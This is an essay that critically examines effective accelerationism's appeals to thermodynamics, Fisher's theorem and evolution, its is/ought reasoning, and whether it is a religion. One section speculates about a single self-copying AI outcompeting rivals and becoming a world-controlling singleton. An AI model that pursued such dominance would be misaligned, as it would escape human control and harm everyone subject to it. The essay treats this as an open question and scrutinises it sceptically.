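Perunov and colleagues illustrated the effect with a particle that can sit in any of three hollows in a row. It starts in the middle, with identical barriers on both sides, so it is equally likely to hop left or right. An outside force then makes the left-hand hollow and the left-hand barrier rise and fall together. The particle tends to hop left when the barrier is low, and the hollow beyond is low then too, so the particle drops into it and gives off heat. If the barriers are $10\,kT$ high, a leftward hop is 148 times as likely as a rightward one when the left-hand barrier is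 lowest, and about 27 times as likely on average over a cycle. The researchers had to choose the motion so that returning to the middle was equally hard from either side. They call the example contrived, and it shows that the mechanism is possible but not that it is common.

Under the hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, something similar happens in large collections of particles. These have so many possible arrangements that a great many should be equally accessible, and the ones that form should then tend to have a history of absorbing and releasing energy well. England himself considers that step speculative until someone tests it in particular systems.

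Several experiments lend the argument some support. Dilip Kondepudi and colleagues put 40 metal beads in oil under a high voltage. The beads started in random positions and gathered into tree-like shapes that carried more current and released heat faster. In another experiment, silver nanoparticles under laser light formed clumps whose shapes depended on the light's frequency and polarisation. The clumps responded more strongly than separate particles to light near the laser's wavelength. In a third experiment, researchers shook a solution of ring-shaped molecules that stack into fibres. Shaking snapped the fibres, and each break made new ends that could grow, so a type that snapped easily could compete with one that normally grew faster.

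England interpreted these results as possible cases of his mechanism, but they don't isolate it. Attributing them to the heat would also require knowing how accessible the alternatives were. The fibres in particular have an ordinary explanation, since they grow faster when there are more ends.

A simulation by England's own group suggests the opposite. Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England modelled a "toy" chemistry in which an outside force drives particles that form and break bonds. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), absorbing a lot of energy helped the system change irreversibly, but it ended in states that were *less* able to absorb energy than the earlier ones. England has compared this kind of outcome to a goblet that shatters when a note makes it vibrate. The glass absorbs energy well just before it breaks, but the shards absorb very little. The heat in the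 equation is a property of the transition between states, but the founders treat it as a property of the final state.

### Why the most dissipative outcome can lose

A library full of paper, in air, would release a vast amount of heat if it burned. The books can nevertheless sit there for centuries, because hardly any of their molecules have enough energy to start the reaction. In the model that Perunov and colleagues used, the rate of a hop depends on the height of the barrier $B$ above the starting energy $E$:

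$$r = r_0\, e^{-(B-E)/kT}.$$

Raising the barrier by $20\,kT$ slows the hop by a factor of about 485 million. The formula doesn't include the heat released after the barrier is crossed.

Kinetics can outweigh dissipation in England's equation too. Suppose outcome A reliably releases $20\,kT$ more heat than B, but lies behind such high barriers that $R(A)$ is smaller than $R(B)$ by a factor of $e^{30}$. If the two are equally disordered, the right-hand side is $20 - 30 = -10$, and B is about 22,000 times as likely as A. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* makes the same objection in general terms and calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". A path that absorbs work is more likely than its reversal, but a different path from the same starting point may be even more likely.

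Even copying depends on the details of the chemistry. Sarkar's *Physico-chemical conditions for self-replication* describes a simulated chemistry in which reaction rates and the attractions between particles can be set separately. Replicators grew exponentially only when they reacted with few kinds of molecule and were copied faster than other reactions used them up.

Heat can also be wasted, as when an idling engine releases heat without moving the car. Perunov and colleagues describe molecular cycles of this sort, in which $\Psi$ and $\Phi$ rise together and cancel out. They state that the path with the highest average dissipation need not be a likely one.

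Some systems even settle into the state that produces the least entropy. Ilya Prigogine, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, proved this for a class of systems under a weak, steady drive. For example, if a current of 3 amps divides between parallel wires of 1 and 2 ohms, 2 amps flow through the first wire and 1 flows through the second, producing 6 watts of heat. Sending all 3 amps through the second wire would produce 18 watts. England accepts that dissipation rates don't have to rise over time, and cites Prigogine's result as an example.

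### From a flask to the universe

The founders write about what "the universe" favours, but England's equation requires surroundings that absorb heat and an outside source that does work on the system. A shaken dish of bacteria has both, and so does the Earth, with sunlight coming in and heat going out to space. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of work, so *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the equation doesn't apply to it.

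It isn't much help with a single planet either. Nearly all the sunlight the Earth absorbs ends up as heat that radiates into space, whether it falls on a forest or bare soil. Plants change how much light the ground reflects, so the totals aren't identical, but life mostly alters the route the energy takes. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly the same total amount of solar energy, yet it has no known life. The two planets differ in temperature, chemistry and history, which a biologist would have to study anyway.

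Entropy alone is a poor guide to where life will be. Black holes hold far more of it than all the stars, and by the critique's calculation, dropping nutrients into one of realistic size would produce more entropy than letting bacteria eat them. A simple preference for entropy would therefore give little reason to favour civilisations. The founders could answer that they care about *how* matter produces entropy, through growth and intelligence, but that preference would be their own, since neither the Crooks relation nor England's equation contains a term for intelligence.

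England has been more careful with words than his admirers. Nautilus (2016) reported that he avoids the words "consciousness" and "information" because he finds them too loaded. The founders' notes start from his work and mention consciousness within a few lines.

### Fisher's theorem

The founders' case for free markets also relies on Fisher's theorem, which they apply to "any collection of organisms". Their version, in which average fitness rises with the total variance, holds for lineages that grow at fixed rates and always breed true. For organisms that reproduce sexually, Fisher's result is narrower. In the usual notation it is

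$$\Delta_s \bar{w} = \frac{V_A}{\bar{w}},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is average fitness, $\Delta_s\bar{w}$ is the part of its change over a generation that comes from natural selection, and $V_A$ is the *additive genetic variance* in fitness. This is the part of the variation that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes. Luck, good feeding and special combinations of genes don't count towards it.

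The restriction matters. Suppose a gene has two equally common variants. Individuals with one of each have a fitness of 1, and those with two of the same have 0.8. If they mate at random, half the population has each fitness, so the average is 0.9 and the variance is 0.01. By the founders' wording, average fitness should rise. But swapping one variant for the other brings no benefit on average, so the additive variance is zero and average fitness stays at 0.9.

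The theorem also leaves out changes in the environment, including changes in competitors. Selection may make hares faster, but if foxes also get faster, the hares may be no better off.

Markets differ from breeding populations in ways that affect the result. In the earlier example of an industry whose two halves grow by 0% and 6% a year, the average keeps rising only if the fast firms stay fast. If the halves swap rates after a year, the average falls from 3% in the first year to about 2.9% in the second, because capital has moved towards the firms that are now slow. Variance therefore does less to raise average growth when firms' growth depends more on luck.

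Even when good management persists, less variance can be better. A safety standard could stop the slow firms' products from failing and raise their growth from 0% to 4%. The variance would fall by eight-ninths, and average growth would rise at once from 3% to 5%. Without the standard, selection between firms would take about 27 years to reach the same average. A rule that held back the best firms would do harm, and the founders may believe that most regulation does this. They would need evidence about regulation to show it, because the theorem doesn't distinguish between rules that help the slowest firms and rules that hold back the best.

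Fitness also means different things for organisms and firms. For an organism, it is roughly the number of surviving offspring. For a firm, the nearest equivalent is growth, and a firm can grow by inventing a vaccine or by dumping its waste in a river. Both count as success in Fisher's mathematics. Many economists have argued that competition finds good uses for new technology better than officials do, and they may well be right, but their arguments are about prices, incentives and scattered knowledge rather than physics.

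### One AI or many?

In July 2026, Verdon and an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" disagreed about where this competition leads. Roon said one superior replicator could take nearly everything. Verdon replied that physics disfavours a singleton, a single agent that controls the world.

Biology offers some support for roon. Perunov and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical microbes in a flask, one of which has a slightly faster enzyme, and expect its descendants to take over. If the slower microbe doubles every 20 minutes and the faster one doubles 1% more often, populations that start equal reach a ratio of about 1,000 to 1 in two weeks, provided that someone keeps supplying food and removing the surplus. An AI system that could copy itself and was slightly better than its rivals at turning computing power into more computing power might pull ahead in the same way.

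That happens in the flask because both microbes need the same food and neither can do anything about the other's advantage. The same paper also has an example that favours Verdon's view. Blue whales and phytoplankton live in the same ocean in very different ways and depend on each other, so it makes no sense to ask which is fitter. AI systems could specialise too, and rivals could copy an innovation or band together against the leader. Roon is therefore justified in saying "could", but only under particular conditions, and nobody knows how closely the AI industry will meet them.

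A winning replicator isn't necessarily a singleton, either. The winning microbe is a population of billions of cells that mutate and compete with each other. Roon's argument doesn't show whether a million copies of one AI model would act as a single agent or pursue separate goals for separate owners.

Verdon's claim is weaker because he appeals to physics for something it doesn't measure. The Crooks relation has no term for the number of agents. England wrote in his 2012 preprint that the "self" in self-replication isn't anywhere in the description of the atoms. An observer has to decide which patterns count as one bacterium. Similarly, a thousand linked data centres might be one agent or a thousand, but they would give off the same heat either way.

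His own creed also makes the claim harder to defend. If the universe exponentially favoured whatever captures the most free energy, a small lead should grow into a large one, as roon concludes. The founders offer a reply in their notes, where they argue that a system that suppresses variety adapts badly and loses to one that doesn't. That is a good reason to expect a rigid empire to fail when it has competitors. But a singleton has none by definition, so it could stagnate for a very long time before a drought, a design fault or something else brought it down. It might also maintain variety internally, as a large company does when it runs several research teams.

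Physics does limit central control in one relevant way, because no signal can travel faster than light. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so an agent spread over many stars couldn't make quick decisions as a unit. On Earth, a signal can reach the far side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second. The limit therefore supports Verdon's argument for galaxies, but people who worry about a singleton are mostly thinking of Earth. He also has political reasons for wanting power spread out, which don't depend on thermodynamics.

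### Which premises hold up

The fluctuation theorems are established, and so is the fact that a flow of energy can create and maintain order. Verdon's 2026 version starts from a correct premise, that living things need free energy to stay alive. It is also well established that better replicators take over when they compete for the same resources and pass on their advantage, but Darwin explained this without thermodynamics.

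Dissipative adaptation is a conjecture. It may describe some driven systems well, but its supporters haven't shown how common those systems are. The founders' view of intelligence and capitalism as faster forms of one physical process is more speculative still. Intelligence helps animals find food and markets respond to scarcity, but the fact that both resemble learning doesn't prove that they follow the same physical law. Verdon's newer link between lasting and capturing ever more energy is also speculative.

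The physics and mathematics that proponents cite do not support three of their claims: that the universe exponentially favours futures with more dissipation, that Fisher's theorem shows unregulated markets to be best, and that physics disfavours a singleton. The first matters most because the 2022 argument presents evolution, intelligence and capitalism as consequences of it. Without it, each of those steps needs its own evidence from biology or economics, and the forecast of ever greater intelligence and energy use becomes an ordinary prediction that could be wrong.

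## Why would a physical tendency tell us what to do?

Even if the founders were right that the universe favours futures that capture more free energy, it would not be obvious that people should help bring those futures about. Buildings have a physical tendency to fall down, and engineers work to prevent it. The founders need a reason why people should assist the tendency they describe rather than resist it.

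### From "is" to "ought"

In Book III of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume observed that every moral writer he had read reasoned for a while about what is the case, then suddenly began making claims about what ought to be. He asked for an explanation, because he couldn't see how the second kind of claim could follow from the first. The founders of effective accelerationism make the same change without explanation when they go from acknowledging their adaptive principle to helping it along.

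Facts still matter in ethics. If a bridge is out, a driver has a good reason to stop, but only because the driver wants to live. Likewise, physics could give the founders one premise of an argument, but they would also need a premise about what people want or value.

Hume illustrated the gap with an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that overtops and kills it. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderous child to a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling, so Hume concluded that the child's guilt can't lie in that relation. The founders use a similar relation to encourage people, arguing in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that our own intelligence would never have emerged if every species among our ancestors had been scared of "evolutionary forks". That may be true, but succession alone is neither a crime nor an achievement. Whether to welcome a successor depends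 on what it is like and what happens to those it succeeds.

He also warned that "natural" has several meanings. If it only means "not miraculous", vice and virtue are equally natural. The founders' phrase "will of the universe" has the same problem. Nobody can break the laws of thermodynamics, so a government that shut down every data centre would comply with them as fully as Extropic does. A duty has to be something a person can fail to do. The founders must therefore mean that people should make a likely outcome even more likely, which doesn't follow from any law of physics.

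### Evolution as a moral guide

T. H. Huxley raised the same problem about evolution in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral feelings had too: "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Knowing where both came from gives no reason to prefer one. By the same reasoning, an official who wants to license AI models and a founder who wants to sell them are both products of the universe, so their origin doesn't show which of them is right.

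Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's best-known defender, blamed some of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red. Verdon uses "fitness" with much the same ambiguity. He told Manifold that accelerationists tie themselves to things with "high fitness in the future", but knowing that something will survive doesn't settle whether we should be glad that it does.

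Huxley went further and said that society makes ethical progress by *combating* the cosmic process. He was attacking the "fanatical individualism" of people who thought the struggle for existence should govern society as well. The Spectator objected the same month that evolution had produced moral law just as it had produced the falcon's beak. John Dewey, in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, thought some of Huxley's own expressions showed that he didn't see ethics and the cosmic process as strictly opposed.

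The Spectator had a point, but it doesn't refute Huxley's first argument. If one process produced both the falcon's beak and the moral law, we can't choose between them by asking which one the process favours. Nor can we choose by opposing nature in everything. Huxley needed the separate premise that people have a duty to use whatever power they have to make life better, and he stated it openly.

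In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore made a related criticism of Herbert Spencer, who had seen moral progress in the evolution of societies from war towards industry and cooperation. Moore replied that showing some conduct to be more evolved doesn't show that it is better, unless "more evolved" simply means "better", in which case calling it better adds nothing. He called the attempt to define goodness in terms like "more evolved" the naturalistic fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he also found this fallacy in hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham, so the objection applies to Verdon's utilitarian opponents too.

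Moore added that Spencer elsewhere gave a different standard, by which life is good if it contains more pleasure than pain. Spencer could therefore have offered evolution as evidence about what makes people happy. That would have been a respectable argument, but its moral conclusion would have depended on the value of happiness.

A well-known weakness of Moore's argument is that two things can be the same even when someone can sensibly wonder whether they are. Someone could once have known that a glass held water and still wondered whether it held H₂O. Goodness might likewise turn out to be persistence or energy capture. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, because this explained how water behaves. A physical theory of goodness would have to fit our confident judgements about what is good and bad, or explain why those judgements are mistaken.

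### Ostwald's energetic imperative

The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who won a Nobel Prize in 1909, had already tried to build an ethics on thermodynamics. His "energetic imperative", also the title of his 1912 book, was to use energy rather than waste it. Free energy can't be recovered once it dissipates, so he thought civilisation advanced by turning a larger share of its raw energy to human purposes. He opposed war partly because it wasted so much energy.

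Ostwald and the founders start from the same law and end up with different advice. If $E$ is the energy a society takes in and $\eta$ is the fraction it puts to use, the useful energy is

$$E_{\text{useful}} = \eta E.$$

Ostwald mainly wanted to raise $\eta$, while the founders mainly want to raise $E$. A household that replaces a 60-watt bulb with an equally bright 8-watt one has done what Ostwald asked, but it has moved slightly down the Kardashev scale unless somebody uses the other 52 watts for something else. Verdon's work on efficient chips is closer to Ostwald's aim than Verdon's slogans are, though he wants to use the saved energy for more intelligence.

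Ostwald needed a moral premise too, since "use" and "waste" depend on somebody's purposes. A well-run poison gas factory may have a high efficiency $\eta$. In a 1909 review of an earlier book by Ostwald, the sociologist Max Weber had complained that Ostwald was presenting value judgements as if they were results of natural science.

### Growth as a good in itself

E/acc's call to accelerate could mean that growth is good, that those who don't grow will disappear, or that growth will happen anyway. The founders and Verdon move between these claims, and each claim needs a different premise to give us a reason to act.

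The moral claim is the simplest. Verdon told Manifold that maximising intelligence, knowledge and free energy capture "are all good things". To get from physics to a duty, he needs the premise that a civilisation with more of them is better, other things being equal. In the comments on the 2022 notes, one reader asked whether we should stop vaccinating, since the spread of viruses is also the will of the universe. A defender supplied roughly this premise, replying that the idea was never to let things happen but to recognise life as the thing worth expanding.

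It is legitimate to start from a value. Utilitarians start from happiness, which they can't derive from physics either. Susana Nuccetelli, in *Moral Knowledge*, observes that evolutionary theorists now seem able to press their challenge in ethics without defining a moral concept in natural terms or inferring an "ought" from the course of evolution. Verdon could also avoid both moves by taking growth as his starting value and using physics only to work out how to achieve it.

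But he would then lose the authority he claims for his ethics. He told Manifold that free energy capture is a better measure of progress partly because it "can be derived from the equations of physics". One can derive a quantity from equations, but not the judgement that more of it is better. He also compares critics who find him insufficiently human-centred to people yelling at Galileo. But Galileo's evidence concerned the Earth's position, which has no bearing on how bad a famine is.

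### "Accelerate or die"

The prudential claim is practical advice, like telling a shopkeeper to modernise before a competitor does, so it does not require a theory of goodness. It assumes that the listener wants something to last and that acceleration is the best way to make it last. Verdon relies on both assumptions when he says on Manifold that people should embrace technology for the sake of "your family, your company", or whatever else they want to persist.

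He supports the second premise by claiming that accelerationists have a "literal evolutionary advantage". He argues that they build useful things, the world rewards them, and their genes and ideas spread, while a doomer in a bunker drops out of the gene pool. He gives no figures. The Amish, whom Hsu jokingly offers as the alternative, are a problem for this argument. They restrict technology severely, yet they have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000 today, mainly by having large families and keeping most of their children in the church. They benefit from the technology of the country around them, so they don't prove that a whole world could live that way, but they do show that a group can refuse much technology and still pass on its genes and beliefs.

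The advice may also be right for each competitor but leave all of them worse off. Suppose each of two companies does best by racing alone and worst by falling behind, and both would rather slow down together than race each other. Each should then race whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had agreed to slow down. "Accelerate or die" fairly describes their position, but that position also gives them a reason to seek an agreement. Verdon answers that such agreements don't hold. If America and China promised to pause, he says, they would secretly carry on. That claim has little to do with thermodynamics. It is about enforcement, and people can dispute it with evidence from treaties and inspections.

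Acceleration can also kill, so anyone who follows the advice in order to survive has to compare the danger of moving slowly with the danger of moving fast.

### If it will happen anyway

Verdon also told Manifold that progress is "inevitable" and that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress". Taken strictly, this gives nobody a reason to help. If an outcome has value $V$, and a person's help raises its probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the expected gain from helping is

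$$V(p_1 - p_0).$$

If an outcome is inevitable, both probabilities are 1, so the gain is zero however large $V$ is, and trying to stop the outcome does no harm either.

Marxists faced the same objection in the 1890s. The legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler asked why anyone would organise a party to bring about socialism if it was certain to come, since nobody forms a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Georgi Plekhanov replied that human effort plays no part in eclipses but is among the causes of social change. This is probably the best reply available to e/acc as well. A harvest can be a safe prediction because farmers will work for it. But if the future e/acc predicts also depends on people working for it, they can ask whether they want it.

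Verdon believes that effort matters. In the same interview he says the world is "way more steerable than you think" and that without his optimism Extropic's technology might have taken another 20 years to appear. He also believes in "hyperstition", the idea that expecting a future helps to bring it about, and fears that doomers will cause the disaster they describe. These beliefs conflict with the idea that nobody can stop progress, but they fit his milder claim that things improve "on a sufficient timescale", with fluctuations along the way. If the milder claim is right, people can still affect when progress happens and what it is like.

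Speed by itself then matters less than one might expect. For someone who thinks civilisation could last a billion years, reaching its next stage ten years earlier adds one part in a hundred million. The state civilisation is in when it gets there, and how people fare on the way, matter much more. Verdon partly agrees, because he says we *can* decide whether to "cause unnecessary suffering on the way there". Yet he also says that suffering, from a physical standpoint, is "not even an objective thing". If so, he can't use physics to work out which suffering is unnecessary, and he must be relying on the ordinary concern for pain that he wanted to replace.

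### Persistence instead of pleasure

His best argument for replacing it is that pleasure and pain are only rough signals of survival, or in his words a "biased and noisy estimator". In statistics, an estimator is a rule for guessing a quantity one can't observe directly. If $p$ is a creature's real prospect of lasting, its feelings give it something like

$$\hat{p} = p + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is a systematic error, or bias, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Sweetness once guided people reasonably well towards nourishing food. It guides them badly in a shop full of sweets. Verdon's proposal is to stop maximising $\hat{p}$ and maximise $p$.

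The proposal is attractive because it can explain what is wrong with maximising the signal. A person who does so may end up at a slot machine, scrolling through videos all day, or "wireheading", which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly. A simple hedonist has trouble saying what is wrong with a life of reliable, electrically produced bliss, and many philosophers reject hedonism for that reason. Verdon can say that the wirehead's reward signal stays high while the thing it is supposed to track declines. The signal can also fail to warn of harm, as when carbon monoxide kills people in their sleep without hurting them.

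But the argument assumes that persistence is the thing worth having. A patient who will die within days whatever anyone does can no longer use her pain to avoid danger, yet a nurse should still give her morphine. If pain mattered only as a signal about survival, there would be no reason to relieve hers.

Farm animals show how much persistence and value can differ. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, most of them in industrial sheds, and few bird species have ever passed on their genes so successfully. Anyone who objects to their living conditions is using a standard other than persistence.

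Persistence doesn't rule out wireheading either. A population of blissful wireheads could persist for a million years if reliable machines fed and guarded it. Verdon would probably say that the population had stopped learning and would eventually meet something it couldn't handle. That may be true, but he would then be objecting to the risk, and his objection would no longer apply if the machines did the learning.

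Energy capture is itself a rough estimator of persistence, as the earlier example of the long-lived bacterial spore showed. So a civilisation that maximised it could fall into the trap Verdon describes, by capturing more energy in ways that make it less likely to persist. People who give up on pleasure as the goal could instead value satisfied preferences, knowledge, friendship or freedom, some of which plainly matter to Verdon.

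### A wildfire, a tyranny and a doctor

By the 2022 standard, a wildfire does better than the forest, and so an arsonist does better than a forester. Judging by persistence reverses that ranking, but it doesn't settle every case. Some pines have cones sealed with resin that open only in heat, and foresters burn such woods deliberately. The fire kills the standing trees but helps the species. If the wind turns towards a village, the foresters put the fire out, regardless of the effect on the pines. Justifying these decisions by persistence requires first choosing whether the trees, the species or the villagers should persist.

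Asked on Manifold for his nightmare, Verdon himself described a tyranny, a world government with a single AI that understands people well enough to "engineer consent for anything". He said he would rather die than let it happen. He also objected on practical grounds that such a state would stagnate and an asteroid might eventually wipe it out.

Suppose a tyranny didn't stagnate, but captured more energy every century and lasted for a million years. Judged by persistence and energy capture, it would do better than a free society that lasted ten thousand. Verdon might insist that no tyranny could manage this, but he had already given a better answer when he called it "no way to live". Most of us would share that judgement about what life is like for the people in it, and it can't come from a standard that only measures how long things last.

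In a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader describes a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus to the ecosystem. He spends the appointment explaining how nitrogen gets back into the soil. The reader asks whether anyone finds this persuasive.

The objection completely defeats the bare instruction to follow nature, because the doctor has his science right but has given no reason to let the patient die. It is less damaging to Verdon, who supports longer lives and wants AI to improve medicine. Even by the 2022 calculations, there is a case for keeping her alive. Her body holds very roughly 600 megajoules of chemical energy, and she gives off about 100 watts while alive, so she would release that much energy by living around ten more weeks.

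A doctor who treated her *because* of that sum would hardly be more reassuring. He might change his mind if the price of electricity changed or someone found a more productive use for her bed. And if the aim is to maximise what Verdon calls the "coherence time of civilization", roughly how long it holds together, one patient makes no measurable difference. The doctor has a reason to save her only if she matters as a person.

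### Persistence of what?

Verdon never settles on what should last. At different points in the Manifold interview, it is a person's genes, their ideas, their family or company, civilisation, "lifelike matter" in general, or machines. He asks how humans might align their culture towards the "persistence of machines", and says he wants to be impartial. He also says he doesn't need to live forever, since he is leaving behind "bits of information" that will outlast him. So the "die" in "accelerate or die" doesn't always refer to a person's death.

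These things can conflict, as he recognises. People, he says, have evolved to maximise the mutual information between their own "selfish bits" and the future. Mutual information measures how much one thing tells you about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. A lineage that never changes, he argues, becomes unfit and dies out, while one that changes quickly loses its connection to what it was.

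If scribes copy a random string of ones and zeros, each working from the previous copy and getting 1% of the symbols wrong, the first copy carries about 0.92 bits of information per symbol about the original. The hundredth carries about 0.013. The scribes have kept a text going, but almost nothing of the original is left in it. Whether they have succeeded depends on whether they were supposed to preserve the original or just to keep some text going.

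Verdon replies by taking a "mean field view", a term from physics for replacing many separate interactions with their average. On this view, every tribe, gene and idea is competing for territory in one big Petri dish. But he doesn't stay impartial among the competitors. He calls people who seek power through AI safety "parasites", clearly as a criticism. Since a parasite such as a tapeworm is very good at persisting, he needs a standard other than persistence to prefer the host.

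## Is effective accelerationism a religion?

Verdon and his co-founder have often written about the process he describes as if it deserved reverence, though physics gives no reason to revere it. Their texts mention faith, a will and a god. Some readers like this language and others find it sinister.

### The vocabulary

The earliest examples of religious language date from July 2022, when Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and aims to follow the "will of the universe". They put the second phrase in quotation marks and explained it as a "thermodynamic bias", so they weren't claiming that the universe has intentions. They didn't put "having faith" in quotation marks, but it comes at the end of several points in favour of free markets and probably means trust, as an economist might have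 faith in competition. Both phrases seem to be figurative expressions of views the founders held.

The word "god" is closer to a joke. In December 2024 Reason quoted a post in which Beff Jezos told rivals that they claimed to be building "an artificial god in the human image", while his side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". He ended with "We are not the same", a stock line from a meme in which the speaker claims a grander motive than someone else's. The post is a deliberate meme, and it also advertises a company that makes unusual chips. People often shorten "thermodynamic god" to "thermo god".

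Verdon had explained this style a year earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023). He gave "thermodynamics being our god" as an example of meta-irony, leaving people unsure whether you are serious. He also said the humour had been camouflage for "deep truths", because critics who care about their status find it hard to argue with a cartoon frog. When Fridman asked him the meaning of it all, he answered without any obvious irony that "the why is thermodynamics".

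Verdon's description of e/acc as a "meta-religion", reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), is harder to interpret because his tone isn't clear from the word alone. But it fits what he told Fridman in earnest. He called e/acc a "meta-heuristic", a thin framework from which people can develop more opinionated versions, and said that a "vacuum of spirituality and culture" had left people open to harmful ideologies. On that reading, a meta-religion would be a template from which people make their own creeds.

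Verdon's use of "gospel" is weaker evidence. In the July 2026 interview with Manifold, he said that Elon Musk's pitch for SpaceX was "straight up e/acc gospel", meaning that Musk's plan for swarms of satellites matched e/acc's aims. He also talked about "converting people". Both are ordinary figures of speech, like the Star Wars phrase about bringing "balance to the force", which he used twice in the same interview. The episode's title, "Machine God of Loving Grace", isn't evidence of Verdon's beliefs, because it echoes the name of the documentary for which Hsu recorded the interview.

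Someone who repeats "thermo god" as a joke might still come to mean it. Verdon told Fridman that he had thought of Beff as just a character, but that the two identities were already merging in his mind before Forbes named him.

### Six marks of a religion

Scholars don't agree on what a religion is. The sociologist Émile Durkheim's 1912 definition requires both beliefs and practices that concern sacred things and unite people in a moral community. A simple test along these lines would be whether a movement has a sacred object, a story of origin and destiny, duties, ritual, community and some authority over its members.

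E/acc's sacred object could be the thermodynamic process itself. Verdon described civilisation to Fridman as "a beautiful machine that has created us" and said e/acc partly means appreciating the principle behind it. Reverence for something impersonal isn't unusual. The ancient Stoics identified god with a fiery, rational principle that runs through nature, and advised people to live in agreement with it. Verdon similarly calls life "a sort of fire that seeks out free energy". But the Stoics believed their fire was wise and provident, whereas thermodynamic processes aren't directed at anyone's welfare.

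Effective accelerationism also has a story of origin and destiny, which runs from the first self-copying matter to a civilisation among the stars. Verdon said on Manifold that climbing the Kardashev scale "is our destiny". Talking to Fridman, he wondered whether our descendants might engineer a new universe and be "somewhat its parents", though he called this "purely conjecture".

Verdon's story doesn't promise anyone an afterlife. He would upload his mind if he could, but he isn't counting on it. He told Fridman, "I am for death," arguing that a king who never died would keep the system from adapting. He still wants people to live longer, partly because a complicated world takes longer to learn. He offers adherents a part in a very long project, which may comfort some people but isn't personal salvation.

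The main duty in e/acc is to accelerate. Verdon says that people have a responsibility to extend life beyond the Earth because "that's the process that brought us here", which sounds like a debt of gratitude. He also admits that a higher purpose is useful. He told Fridman that feeling he is contributing to the growth of the machine is inspiring and "also a sort of neuro hack" that helps him work late. He says he aims to keep subcultures competing for people's attention, not to tell people how to live, so e/acc has no rules about daily matters such as food, marriage or prayer.

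Effective accelerationism has little ritual. Verdon conceded to Fridman that "sometimes we do cult-like things", but said there were no ceremonies or robes. "Not yet," said Fridman, and Verdon agreed, apparently joking. The nearest thing to liturgy is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Andreessen, who endorses the movement. In *Vibe-coding Religion*, Bianchi compares its dozens of sentences beginning "We believe" to a catechism, and takes the "techno-capital machine" to be its god. The sentences do resemble a catechism, but party platforms repeat "We believe" too. People learn and recite a catechism together, and there is no sign that adherents do this with Andreessen's essay.

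E/acc does have a loose community. The New Atlantis reads the "e/acc" in executives' display names as a sign of solidarity, and Verdon set out to build a group whose members help each other "do hard things". He also told Manifold that depressed doomers had written to him to say that e/acc had saved them, and that they had become hopeful and started companies instead of joining AI safety labs. These stories resemble religious conversions, but Verdon is the only source for them, and people whom his posts made more anxious had less reason to write and thank him.

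E/acc has almost no authority over its members. Studio Dirt calls the early posts "canonical", but nobody can make an adherent accept them. Nobody collects dues or expels heretics, and members can leave by deleting "e/acc" from their profiles. E/acc resembles a religion much more in its texts than in its practice. By Durkheim's definition it isn't a religion, and Verdon's description on Manifold, "It's like philosophy", is more accurate.

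### Giulio Prisco and the cult charge

Giulio Prisco, who writes the newsletter Turing Church, welcomes the religious language. In December 2023 he quoted the founders' sentence about the "will of the universe" and agreed that "we should align with the will of the universe", dropping the quotation marks they had put around the phrase. He grouped e/acc with cosmism, a tradition rooted in nineteenth-century Russia that gives humanity a mission in space, and he hoped that our descendants would become "cosmic engineers".

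Prisco didn't call e/acc a religion, and about adopting the e/acc label himself he said only "Perhaps I will." He also suspected that explaining life and consciousness would take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. So he accepted the future e/acc describes but doubted that its founders' physics was enough to explain how it would come about. Religious believers often treat proofs of God's existence similarly, as welcome support for something they would believe anyway. If other adherents are like him, refuting the thermodynamics won't change many minds.

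Critics use the same religious language as an accusation. In October 2023 The Information quoted "It's a Cult" in the headline of a report on e/acc. The opinion piece in Adevărul calls accelerationism the new religion of modernity and links Beff Jezos with the phrase "thermodynamic priest". It ends by describing a religion that needs no temples because it has data centres, and whose only commandment is "accelerate". It also warns that pessimists can turn their guesses about the future into dogma.

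On the podcast The Gray Area, the journalist Sigal Samuel discussed how successionists, who want AI to inherit the world from humanity, borrow from old ideas of salvation and transcendence in their hopes for AI. Her account doesn't necessarily apply to everyone who uses the e/acc tag.

When Fridman asked whether e/acc was a cult, he mentioned groupthink and the chanting sheep in *Animal Farm*. Verdon first asked him to define "cult". He accepted that people tend to agree with their neighbours, but said that e/acc had no formal organisation and that he shouldn't control it. He argued that cults usually stop people from leaving or starting rival versions, while e/acc encourages both. One such version is d/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Verdon described it without hostility as an attempt to find a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety.

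This is a good answer to the charge that e/acc controls its members. It is a weaker answer to the charge of groupthink, because people can copy each other without a leader. It also doesn't show that e/acc isn't a religion, since Protestants have been founding rival churches for five hundred years. Verdon also wanted many variants because they would make the movement "very hard to pinpoint and stop".

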